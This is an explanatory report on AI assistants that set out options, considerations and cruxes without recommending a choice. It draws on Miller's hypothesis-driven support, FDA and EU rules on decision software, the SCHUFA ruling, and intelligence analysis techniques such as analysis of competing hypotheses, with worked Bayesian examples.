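# AI decision support that frames a choice without recommending one

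## What it means to frame a decision without recommending

Decision support is software that helps a person make a decision but leaves the choice to them. People use it for medical diagnoses, financial planning and everyday purchases. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) describes the dominant design, in which a model makes a prediction, the software turns it into a recommendation, and the user accepts or rejects it. An AI assistant can instead frame the decision, which means setting out the options, the considerations, the tensions between them and the questions the choice depends on, without saying which option to take. Some researchers think this is safer when the stakes are high, because users cannot follow a wrong recommendation if they are not given one.

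### One decision, two replies

Take an invented case. The board of a small-town hospital has to decide whether to close its maternity ward. The ward delivers about 300 babies a year and loses £2 million. Three of its eight midwife posts are vacant, and the nearest other maternity ward is 40 minutes away by road. The chair of the board types all this into an AI assistant and asks what to do. The assistant might reply like this:

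> I recommend closing the ward. With 300 births a year, your staff see too few emergencies to stay in practice, and you can't cover the night shifts. I also recommend sending births to the regional hospital and spending part of the saving on an extra ambulance and a local antenatal clinic.

Or it might reply like this:

> You have at least three options: keep the ward, close it, or replace it with a midwife-led unit that takes only low-risk births. Keeping it spares families a 40-minute drive, which matters most to the few each year who have an emergency in labour. But staff on a ward this small get little practice with emergencies, so the care may be weaker. The £2 million also comes out of the hospital's other services. Two questions could change the answer. Can you fill the three vacant posts within a year? If not, you can't staff the ward safely, which leaves the other two options. And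 how many of last year's emergencies gave warning before labour? If nearly all of them did, a midwife-led unit could send those mothers elsewhere in time.

An *option* is a course of action open to the person deciding. The second reply lists three, while the chair had mentioned only two. A *consideration* is anything that counts for or against an option, whether a fact (the drive takes 40 minutes) or something people care about (having children born in the town). A *tension* exists when two considerations favour different options, so that serving one means giving up some of the other. The wish for short journeys favours keeping the ward and the wish for well-practised staff favours closing it, so the board cannot fully satisfy both.

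A *crux* is a question whose answer would change which option is best. Many open questions are not cruxes. If no plausible rent for the empty ward would change the ranking of the options, the board can decide without knowing the rent. The question about the vacant posts is a crux because one possible answer would rule out an option.

The first reply is a *recommendation*, or verdict, which is an output that names one option or answer as the one to adopt. The definition includes answers because much of the research concerns questions of fact. Software that labels a photographed mole "melanoma" has made a recommendation in this sense, even though the label doesn't include advice on what to do.

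The second reply also contains many judgements. The assistant judged which options to mention and which questions could change the answer, and a sufficiently slanted list can amount to a recommendation even if it doesn't state one. The reply also makes conditional claims, such as the one about what follows if the posts stay empty. These claims belong in a framing because they tie an option to the answer to a question but leave that answer open.

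### Abstaining, explaining and questioning

An assistant that tells a board's chair "this is a decision for the board" has abstained. The reply misleads nobody, but it doesn't help the chair decide. Designers often tie abstention to confidence, so the system answers when it is fairly sure and declines when it is not. An assistant that frames a decision withholds its recommendation however confident the model is, but provides the rest of the analysis.

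Explaining is harder to tell apart from framing, because an explained recommendation also contains reasons, but the user gets different reasons from each. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) examines contrastive explanation, a common form of explainable AI in which the system tells the user why it chose one answer over another. Miller considers this a form of persuasion, because it gives evidence for the recommended option and against its rivals. Board members who lean towards keeping the ward would learn why the assistant ranked that option lower, but not the best case for it or the main weakness of closing. Cognitive forcing delays the recommendation until people have worked on the problem themselves, for instance by committing to their own answer. Miller counts this as an improvement, but the information still concerns only the machine's preferred answer.

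Questioning, by contrast, has the person supply the analysis. Quan and Chin cite earlier work on conversational assistants that ask the user probing questions and do as little of the analysis as possible. Their own assistant, SERA, comes close to this. Participants choose between two options whose features they uncover one at a time, and they type notes on what seems important. SERA condenses the notes into a neutral summary, adding nothing of its own, then asks what the participant's priorities are or what they still need to know. An assistant built this way would not tell a chair about midwife-led units if the chair had never heard of them, whereas a framing should include them. A tutor's questions can also amount to a recommendation, if they lead towards an answer the tutor already has in mind.

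These kinds of help can appear together on one screen, but they are separable. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, treat an AI interface as a collection of separate pieces of information, or cues, each of which can influence a decision in its own way. They built eight cues for doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One cue points out unusual features of the case, another shows what other doctors did, and another recommends a treatment plan. A designer or experimenter can remove the recommendation and leave the other cues in place.

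### Where framing sits on the scales of automation

Engineers were working out how much of a decision to give a machine long before chatbots existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and introduced a ten-level scale of automation that designers still use. The table paraphrases the levels as *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated them, and shows the kind of help each one corresponds to.

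| Level | What the computer does | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Abstaining |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Framing |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Framing |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Recommending |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Acting |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Acting |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Acting |
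| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Acting |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Acting |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone | Acting |

The line between framing and recommending falls between levels 3 and 4. But the scale fits framing poorly in one respect, because it tracks only the alternatives offered and who acts on them. A bare list reading "keep, close, convert" and the full reply with its tensions and cruxes both sit at level 2, though the full reply is far more helpful.

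Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An assistant that frames a decision automates much of the analysis but stays at or below level 3 for selection. An assistant that recommends may do the same analysis, but it reaches level 4 for selection.

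Safety engineers have not usually worried about the one level between framing a choice and recommending an option. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) includes nearly the same ten levels in its human factors design standard. Under its chapter on automation, FAA's *Automation* (2003), designers of systems for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk should not automate beyond suggesting a preferred alternative. The standard therefore lets a machine recommend an option even when the danger is high, but not act on it. The argument for framing is that this limit should be one level lower.

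### Miller's proposal

Tim Miller, a computer scientist then at the University of Melbourne, made the best-known recent case for decision support that doesn't recommend a choice. Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and hardly ever offers an opinion. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they preferred, three people out of more than 100 chose Bluster. This is weak evidence about how people behave, and Miller does not rely on it. Miller predicts that people using real tools will often choose whichever approach takes less effort, and get worse results.

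Miller argues that most decision software resembles Bluster. Its users follow wrong recommendations (*overreliance*) and reject correct ones (*underreliance*) because they have no good way to tell which is which. Explanations were supposed to fix this, but in several of the experiments Miller reviews, people barely engaged with them. Miller traces the failure to two causes, one of which is users' lack of control, since the machine picks which option gets examined and the user can only respond.

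The other is a mismatch with how people reason. A person faced with something puzzling thinks of a few possible causes, looks for evidence that bears on each, settles on the cause that fits best and revises it if new evidence turns up. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. An explained recommendation gives the user a different puzzle. A doctor who receives a diagnosis with an explanation has to work out why the software produced it, rather than what explains the patient's symptoms.

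Miller therefore proposes *hypothesis-driven support*, also called evaluative AI, in which the software shows evidence for and against hypotheses without choosing between them. The paper sketches a version for skin lesions. The software highlights the three of seven possible diagnoses that are reasonably likely, and the doctor picks one to examine. It might withhold the exact probabilities so that the doctor does not fixate on the top one. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the supporting evidence is the lesion's location on the back, its colour, its scarring and its occasional bleeding. The evidence against is its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of colour. The doctor can then open another diagnosis and see the evidence for and against it.

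Evidence against a hypothesis matters most to Miller, who cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence that it was wrong. This suggests that a balanced list of options may not be enough. Miller's software suits the more successful approach because the user chooses the hypothesis. The reply about the maternity ward, by contrast, sets out everything at once, before the board has committed to anything.

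Miller's proposal is also narrower than framing in general. Miller lists six things good decision support should do: help people identify options, foresee outcomes, judge which outcomes are likely, see how each option would affect the people concerned, weigh trade-offs, and understand the tool itself. By Miller's scoring, hypothesis-driven support is the only approach in the comparison that does all of these except the fourth. That gap is tolerable when diagnosing a skin lesion, because what the lesion is doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But the board's decision depends heavily on what the town values, and a framing that left this out would miss a large part of the problem.

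Miller recommends the approach for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A recommendation may serve better for quick or low-stakes choices, or for decisions at great scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, repeats those conditions and names medicine, law and critical infrastructure as fields that meet them. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental load. The 2023 paper reports no trial of the idea, but Le, Miller and colleagues have since run some, described in *Towards the New XAI* (2024).

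### The argument in four premises

The general claim is that when a decision matters and a person must answer for it, an assistant that frames the choice is safer than one that recommends an option. Four premises support this claim.

1. Breaking a judgement into parts improves it, or at least does no harm.
2. AI models frame more reliably than they recommend.
3. People catch errors in a framing more easily than errors in a recommendation.
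4. People given only a framing follow less bad advice, without losing the benefit of good advice.

"Safer" means something slightly different in each case. *Decomposition* means breaking a judgement into smaller parts that people can examine one at a time, and here "safer" compares two ways of reaching a conclusion. A board that considers staffing, travel and money separately should be wrong less often than one that votes on its overall impression. The argument could still use the weaker claim that decomposition does no harm. Framing would then take the board some time, and the case for any benefit would have to rest on the other premises.

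When the question is how reliable models are, "safer" describes the assistant's output before anyone reads it. A verdict is right or wrong (or, in the ward case, better or worse supported). A framing can go wrong in more ways. It can state a falsehood, present a question as a crux when it isn't one, or leave out an option. Its *coverage* is the share of the important options or considerations that it includes. Coverage of 80 per cent is not directly comparable to 80 per cent correct verdicts, because the two percentages measure different things. A fair test would count how often each kind of output contains a flaw serious enough to lead a reader who trusted it to the wrong decision.

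The premise about catching errors concerns whether people notice the assistant's mistakes before they act. Suppose the assistant has misread the drive as 20 minutes. A framing states that figure, so a board member who knows the road will object. A recommendation to close the ward may never mention it. If the assistant has instead overlooked the midwife-led unit, the framing contains no false sentence to object to, and someone has to notice that the unit is missing. Safety in this sense is the share of serious errors, including omissions, that people find before they act. The damage depends on both this share and the model's reliability, because harmful errors are those the assistant makes and the reader misses. A model that framed choices no better than it recommended them could still be safer to use for framing if readers caught more of its mistakes that way.

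The last premise is about the decisions people end up making, and it is the one that experiments can test most directly. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the assistant's recommendation would be right. In those cases, people who see the recommendation decide correctly at rate *a*, and people who see only a framing do so at rate *b*. In the remaining cases, where the recommendation would be wrong, the two rates are *c* and *d*. Framing then produces more correct decisions overall when

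(1 − *p*)(*d* − *c*) > *p*(*a* − *b*).

The left side is what people gain by not seeing bad advice, and the right side is what they lose by not seeing good advice. An invented example shows how much depends on *p*. Suppose people decide correctly 95 per cent of the time when they see a right recommendation and 30 per cent of the time when they see a wrong one. With framing alone, they decide correctly in 85 per cent of the cases where the machine is right and 60 per cent of those where it is wrong. If the machine is right 60 per cent of the time, framing leads to 75 correct decisions in 100, compared with 69 for recommending. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, framing leads to 82.5, compared with 88.5 for recommending. The two designs do equally well when the machine is right 75 per cent of the time.

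As worded, the premise is stricter than the inequality because it requires that people lose nothing when the advice would have been good (*b* no lower than *a*). If that were true, framing would lead to more correct decisions than recommending for any machine that ever made mistakes. Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. A hospital that closes a maternity ward by mistake may never be able to recruit the staff again, while one that keeps it open a year too long loses £2 million. If framing mostly prevented irreversible mistakes, it could be the safer design even with fewer correct decisions in total.

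## When a list of options amounts to a recommendation

An assistant can make clear which option it favours without saying "I recommend". The definition of a recommendation easily separates the two replies to the hospital board, but other outputs are harder to classify. Experimenters still have to classify them, because comparing framing with recommending means little if the framing contains a hidden recommendation. Regulators and judges have had to draw a similar line, and have drawn it in three different places.

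### Six hard cases

A list ranked by overall merit is a recommendation. Suppose the assistant ranks closing the ward first, converting it to a midwife-led unit second, and keeping it third. The list includes a runner-up, but a board that trusts the assistant will conclude that it should close the ward. If the assistant instead ranks the options by one stated criterion, such as cost, the board must still decide how much that criterion matters. Ranking the same options by travel time would reverse the order. Readers may take the first item in any list as the favourite, even when the order means nothing. Listing the options alphabetically, and labelling the list as alphabetical, reduces that risk.

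Whether a list with probabilities contains a recommendation depends on what the probabilities describe. "Closing is 70 per cent likely to be the best choice" is a recommendation with a confidence level. "You have a 20 per cent chance of filling the posts within a year" is only a consideration, because the board still has to weigh the risk. Diagnosis is harder to classify. Software that rates a mole as 80 per cent likely to be benign and 20 per cent likely to be melanoma gives a verdict on what the mole most probably is, but not on how to treat it. A doctor may well remove a mole that has a one-in-five chance of being melanoma.

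A list with only one option is a recommendation, even under the heading "Options", because the board has nothing else to adopt. That recommendation may be right, and if the other courses really are unacceptable, an assistant that invented alternatives to fill out the list would mislead the board. It would do better to admit that it is making a recommendation and explain which options it excluded and why, so that the board can check the exclusions.

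A list of options to avoid amounts to a full recommendation when it leaves only one option. The warning "Don't keep the ward open with three posts empty" rules out one of the board's three options. The assistant has judged whether to keep the ward as it is, but the board must still choose between closing and converting it. If the board had only two options, the same warning would settle the choice. Designers have reason to like such lists, since a warning can prevent the worst mistakes and leave the rest of the choice open. Researchers have tried an "Options to Avoid" panel with doctors treating sepsis.

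Slanted wording is a harder case for the definition. A list could have three points for and three against each option, yet be worded so that closing the ward "brings the service up to modern standards" and keeping it "continues to prop up a loss-making unit". The list passes the definition as worded because no sentence names an option to adopt, but it clearly favours closure and should count as a recommendation. It is arguably worse than an open recommendation, because the board has no stated conclusion to question and may think it reached the conclusion by itself.

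The last case is a crux whose answer the user already knows. In the ward example, the assistant told the board that it could not staff the ward safely unless it filled the three posts within a year. Suppose the chair has advertised those posts for three years without an applicant. For the chair, the crux rules out keeping the ward as surely as a warning would. If the assistant did not know about the advertisements, this is still framing, because the assistant supplied the conditional claim, the chair supplied the answer, and the board can dispute either. But if the chair mentioned the advertisements in the original message, the assistant had the answer too. Presenting the question as open would then be a polite way of ruling the option out, and should count as a verdict against it.

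### A working test

It is better to ask whether a reader could predict from the output which option the system favours than to search the text for a sentence that names one, because the search misses slanted wording and known cruxes. One way to test this is to show the user's message and the assistant's reply to people with no stake in the decision and ask them which option the assistant favours, allowing "can't tell" as an answer. If most of them name the same option, the reply probably amounts to a recommendation. They need to see the user's message because in cases like the unfilled posts, the question looks open until one knows what the chair has already said.

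The test needs a correction when the facts strongly favour one option. If the ward delivered ten babies a year and had no midwives, even a scrupulous framing would lead readers to expect closure, and penalising the assistant for that would push designers towards false balance. A comparison group that reads only the chair's message helps correct for this. If 12 of 30 people in that group think an adviser would favour closing, and 14 of another 30 who also read the assistant's reply think the assistant favours closing, the reply has added almost nothing to that impression.

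If 27 of the 30 think so, something in the reply has changed their expectations. It may be a relevant fact that the chair had not mentioned, such as a rule on minimum staffing, which belongs in a framing, or it may be loaded wording. The designer should find out which, and could do so by moving the flattering phrases from closing to keeping and running the test again. If the readers' guesses shift toward keeping, the wording was responsible.

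A reply can pass the test and still influence the reader's choice, because the test catches only recommendations that readers can recognise. If the assistant leaves out the midwife-led unit, readers cannot detect a preference about an option they have never seen. The order and number of options can also sway people who notice no preference.

### Form: one answer or several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors make decisions. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes such software from the device rules if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. It must also support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and let the professional independently review the basis for them. FDA counts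 lists of treatment options as "recommendations", so the word has a broader meaning in this law than in this report. FDA calls a single answer a "specific" output or directive.

FDA published an interpretation of these criteria in September 2022, which Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) transcribes despite its title. Software met the criterion on recommendations if it offered a list of options, prioritised or not, but failed if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment. FDA's reason was automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It reasoned that users who see a single output are more likely to accept it without considering other information than users who see a list. FDA also treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, so software that produced one failed the criterion.

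Counting the answers made FDA's criterion easy to apply, but ranked lists counted the same as unranked ones. Software that ranked drug A above drug B met the criterion and software that named only drug A did not, though a doctor who trusted either one would prescribe drug A. A developer could apparently meet the criterion by adding a second drug. The law firm Frier Levitt reports that critics often accused FDA of forcing developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines supported a single best option.

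FDA revised its position in January 2026. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), came out on 29 January and replaced a version from 6 January. A single specific output still fails the criterion, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that offers a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The policy now also covers some risk scores, including software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but not software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

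FDA's reasoning has changed along with the rule. The agency now deals with urgent decisions under the criterion on independent review, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for a recommendation. It has also moved its discussion of automation bias to that criterion, and the discussion no longer mentions single outputs.

As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out, FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". In practice, the developer or the software itself will often judge whether any other option qualifies. If the software wrongly dismisses an alternative, the doctor sees only the mistaken answer, when a list would have helped.

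Framing a choice without recommending an option does not guarantee an exemption under either version. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so an assistant that sets out treatment options for patients remains a device, although FDA may choose not to enforce the rules against it. Miller's proposed tool for skin lesions would also be a device if it analysed a photograph of the lesion, even if it did not choose a diagnosis.

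### Task: preparing an assessment or making one

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, and companies that provide or use AI for these purposes take on extra obligations. Article 6(3) exempts a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also meet one of four conditions, as summarised by the law firm Cuatrecasas: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of something a person has already completed, detects patterns in decision-making without replacing human assessment, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

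The exemption does not apply to a system on the Annex III list that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them automatically, for instance their finances or performance at work. Such a system is always high-risk. A compliance guide from Burns Media gives the example of a hiring tool that seems preparatory but profiles the candidates.

The condition on preparatory tasks probably covers less framing than it seems to, even though an assistant that sets out considerations is preparing someone else's assessment. In draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission said that all four conditions need a narrow reading because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The requirement about material influence is a further obstacle, since a useful framing changes what people decide at least some of the time. The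 law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and telling a loan officer which questions should settle an application goes well beyond that.

Providers judge for themselves whether their system qualifies, under the supervision of national authorities, and much depends on the purpose they describe in their instructions and marketing. The general chapter of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the product's overall presentation promotes them. On the Commission's reading, a company that sells a chatbot as useful for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses would be offering a high-risk system. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice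 can give an authoritative interpretation.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the rules for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Providers who rely on Article 6(3) must still document their assessment before releasing the system and register the system in an EU database.

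### Effect: how strongly people rely on the output

The EU Court of Justice took a different approach in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A person refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

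The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

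The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to make SCHUFA explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court closed the gap by treating the score itself as a decision when the bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank formally decides. It did not say how often a bank must follow a score to meet that test.

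### One loan application under all three tests

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an AI assistant, and a customer with an irregular income applies to borrow £15,000. The assistant could produce any of the four outputs in the table. The FDA does not regulate loans, so the column on form uses the FDA's distinction by analogy. SCHUFA concerned a score, so applying its reasoning to lists also extends the ruling.

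| Output | Form (FDA) | Task (Article 6(3)) | Effect (SCHUFA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse the loan" | Specific output | High-risk, because it profiles the customer | A decision if officers nearly always follow it |
| A score of 35 out of 100 | Specific output in 2022, sometimes tolerated since 2026 | High-risk, for the same reason | A decision if officers nearly always refuse low scores |
| Four options ranked by merit, with refusal at the top | List of options | High-risk, for the same reason | A decision if officers nearly always take the top option |
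| The same four options unranked, with considerations and cruxes | List of options | High-risk, for the same reason | Probably not a decision, unless officers find a favourite in it and nearly always follow it |

The task column has the same entry in every row because every output evaluates the customer's finances. The bank therefore could not avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules by switching from recommending to framing. That switch would satisfy the test of form, but so would a ranked list, and a bank could also satisfy it by adding three options that no officer would ever choose.

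The test of effect is the hardest to game, but it is also the hardest to apply in advance because it depends on how people use the list. The same ranked list could amount to a decision at a bank where officers always take the top option, but serve only as information at a bank where they choose another option half the time. A bank can't tell which applies until its officers have used the assistant for a while.

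The working test, unlike FDA, treats the ranked list as a recommendation, and a designer can run it before releasing the assistant. But it measures whether readers can tell which option the system favours, while the Court asked what people do with the output. A loan officer, for example, may know that the assistant favours refusal and still approve the loan.

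## How structured analytic techniques break a judgement into parts

The argument for framing starts from the premise that breaking a judgement into parts improves it, or at least does no harm. Intelligence agencies have long relied on that premise in training analysts to use *structured analytic techniques*, which are written step-by-step procedures that make reasoning explicit and open to challenge. In the best known, *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), an analyst uses a matrix to rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

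### Why the agencies adopted them

Richards Heuer, who devised ACH, spent 24 years in the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs its spies, before moving to the analytic side in 1975. His interest in how analysts reach conclusions came partly from the case of Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB defector whom some CIA officers believed to be a Soviet plant. Heuer wrote a series of articles for the agency between 1978 and 1986 and collected them in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

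Heuer thought analysts usually settle on an answer too early. They pick the one that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. Much of that evidence would also support other answers, which they never examine. Heuer doubted that warning people about this habit would help much, because part of the trouble is memory. Most people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and while four factors have six possible links between them, eight have 28. Heuer recommended splitting the problem into parts and writing them down, as most people would to multiply 46 by 78.

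As a precedent, Heuer quotes a letter that Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772 to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on an important decision. Franklin didn't know enough about the circumstances to say what Priestley should do, so he explained how to decide. He suggested listing the reasons for and against in two columns over several days, then crossing out reasons that balanced each other, sometimes one against two, until it was clear which side outweighed the other.

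Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytic directorate from 1993 to 1996, read through papers it had already published. In the introduction to Heuer's book, the CIA veteran Jack Davis reports that MacEachin judged about a third of the papers meant to help policymakers to have no discernible argument for their conclusions, and another third to have a flawed one.

Good practice then became official policy because of two failures by US intelligence agencies. The agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq they wrongly judged that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Inquiries into the attacks concentrated on relations between the CIA and the FBI, but RAND, a research institute that interviewed analysts across the agencies, considered analysis central as well.

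Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* that December. Under its provision titled *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, reviewers must check that analysts separate intelligence from their own assumptions and include "alternative analyses" where appropriate. *Smart savvy insightful analytic tradecraft to enable homeland security* describes alternative analysis as an earlier name for structured techniques. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) says the Act mandated these techniques, but the Act's wording is looser than that.

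The standard public manual on structured analytic techniques is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, published in March 2009, which describes a dozen of them. An earlier edition was in use by March 2008, when the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a companion primer for its own analysts. The techniques also spread through other NATO countries, but Borg and Gustafson (2025), in *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, found no uniform way of teaching them. Americans tend to treat the techniques as separate tools, while Europeans tend to treat them as parts of one method. A trial of a single technique therefore tests the American approach better than the European one.

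### Three simpler techniques

Most of the techniques are easier to use than ACH. In a *key assumptions check*, analysts write down what they are taking for granted and question each item. The hospital board might discover that it was assuming the regional hospital had room for another 300 births a year. In *devil's advocacy*, someone argues as strongly as possible against the prevailing view, even if they share it. *Indicators* are observable events that analysts list in advance and check at intervals. If the board kept the ward open, it could track applications for the midwife posts to learn early whether its plan was failing.

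In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce sort the techniques by purpose. Some expose assumptions and arguments, others challenge current thinking, and the rest help analysts come up with new ideas.

### The eight steps of ACH

Heuer explains the procedure in a chapter called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. As an example, Heuer uses made-up evidence to assess whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. The hypotheses are that Iraq will do nothing, sponsor minor terrorist acts, or plan a major attack.

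1. **List the hypotheses.** Analysts with different perspectives brainstorm together and delay criticism until every possibility is on the table. They keep any hypothesis that is merely unproven, such as that the enemy is deceiving them, because a competent deception would leave little evidence.
2. **List the evidence and arguments.** The list includes the analysts' own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't, such as an army that has not prepared to attack.
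3. **Build the matrix.** Hypotheses go across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst takes one item at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. The aim is to find *diagnostic evidence*, which is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. A fever shows that a patient is ill but says little about which illness it is. A public statement by Saddam Hussein is similarly useless here, since he might say the same thing whatever he planned. Longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because they are likelier if Iraq is preparing to retaliate.
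4. **Refine the matrix.** The analyst rewords, adds or merges hypotheses, and moves evidence with no diagnostic value to a separate list.
5. **Draw tentative conclusions.** The analyst now reads down the columns, one hypothesis at a time, and tries to disprove each one. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the likeliest.
6. **Test how much depends on a few items.** In the Iraq example, the strongest argument against inaction is an assumption that Saddam could not accept the loss of face. If that is wrong, the conclusion may be too.
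7. **Report the likelihood of every hypothesis.** Policymakers may need a fallback plan in case one of the less likely hypotheses turns out to be true.
8. **Name milestones to watch for.** These are indicators that events are taking a different course. Choosing them in advance makes it harder for analysts to explain away a surprise.

Step 6 is the closest to a search for cruxes, although the answer to the question it raises would change which hypothesis is most likely rather than which option is best.

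### Counting only the minuses

The version of ACH that Mandel and colleagues examine uses arithmetic for step 5. The analyst rates each item of evidence from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative ratings. In their example, hypothesis A has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so the analyst ranks B as more likely, even though four of the five items are highly consistent with A.

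Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, can give the opposite answer. It starts with how probable each hypothesis was beforehand, and multiplies that by the probability of seeing each piece of evidence if the hypothesis were true. For *n* independent items of evidence,

P(hypothesis given the evidence) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(item 1 given the hypothesis) × … × P(item *n* given the hypothesis).

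The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the total for all the hypotheses makes the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

ACH has no official conversion from ratings to probabilities, but suppose ratings of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 mean the evidence had a 90, 75, 50, 25 and 10 per cent chance of appearing if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the chances for A gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.066. For B, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.023. If the two hypotheses were equally likely initially, A is now nearly three times as likely as B.

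### The Zuma task

Mandel and colleagues devised a fictitious case whose answer can be calculated with Bayes' rule. Four tribes live in a region called Zuma: the Acanda (5 per cent of the population), Bango (20), Conda (30) and Dengo (45). Analysts must judge which tribe a detainee belongs to. They know how common each of 12 characteristics is in each tribe, and which characteristics the detainee has. The detainee is under 40, uses social media, speaks both local languages, has a job and wears traditional clothing, but lacks the other six characteristics, such as practising a religion and having a large family.

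For the Conda, the calculation starts with the base rate of 0.30. Since 90 per cent of Conda are under 40 and 25 per cent use social media, the next two factors are 0.90 and 0.25. When the detainee lacks a characteristic, the factor is the share of the tribe that also lacks it. Only 10 per cent of Conda practise a religion, so not practising one contributes 0.90. With all 12 characteristics, the product is

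0.30 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.60,

or about 2.56 in a million. The equivalent for the Acanda is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.75,

or about 0.46 in a million. The four products add up to 5.56 in a million, so the probability that the detainee is Conda is 2.56 ÷ 5.56, or 46 per cent.

The last column of the table shows the result of counting minuses if an analyst converted the percentages to ratings on the scale above, with 40 per cent also counting as −1. This conversion is only an illustration, and other analysts would rate the evidence differently.

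| Tribe | Base rate | Product (per million) | Probability by Bayes' rule | Illustrative ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 0.46 | 8% | −7 |
| Bango | 20% | 0.82 | 15% | −7 |
| Conda | 30% | 2.56 | 46% | −7 |
| Dengo | 45% | 1.71 | 31% | −9 |

Three tribes tie for first place on the ACH score, although one of them is more than five times as probable as another. The Dengo come last but should be second.

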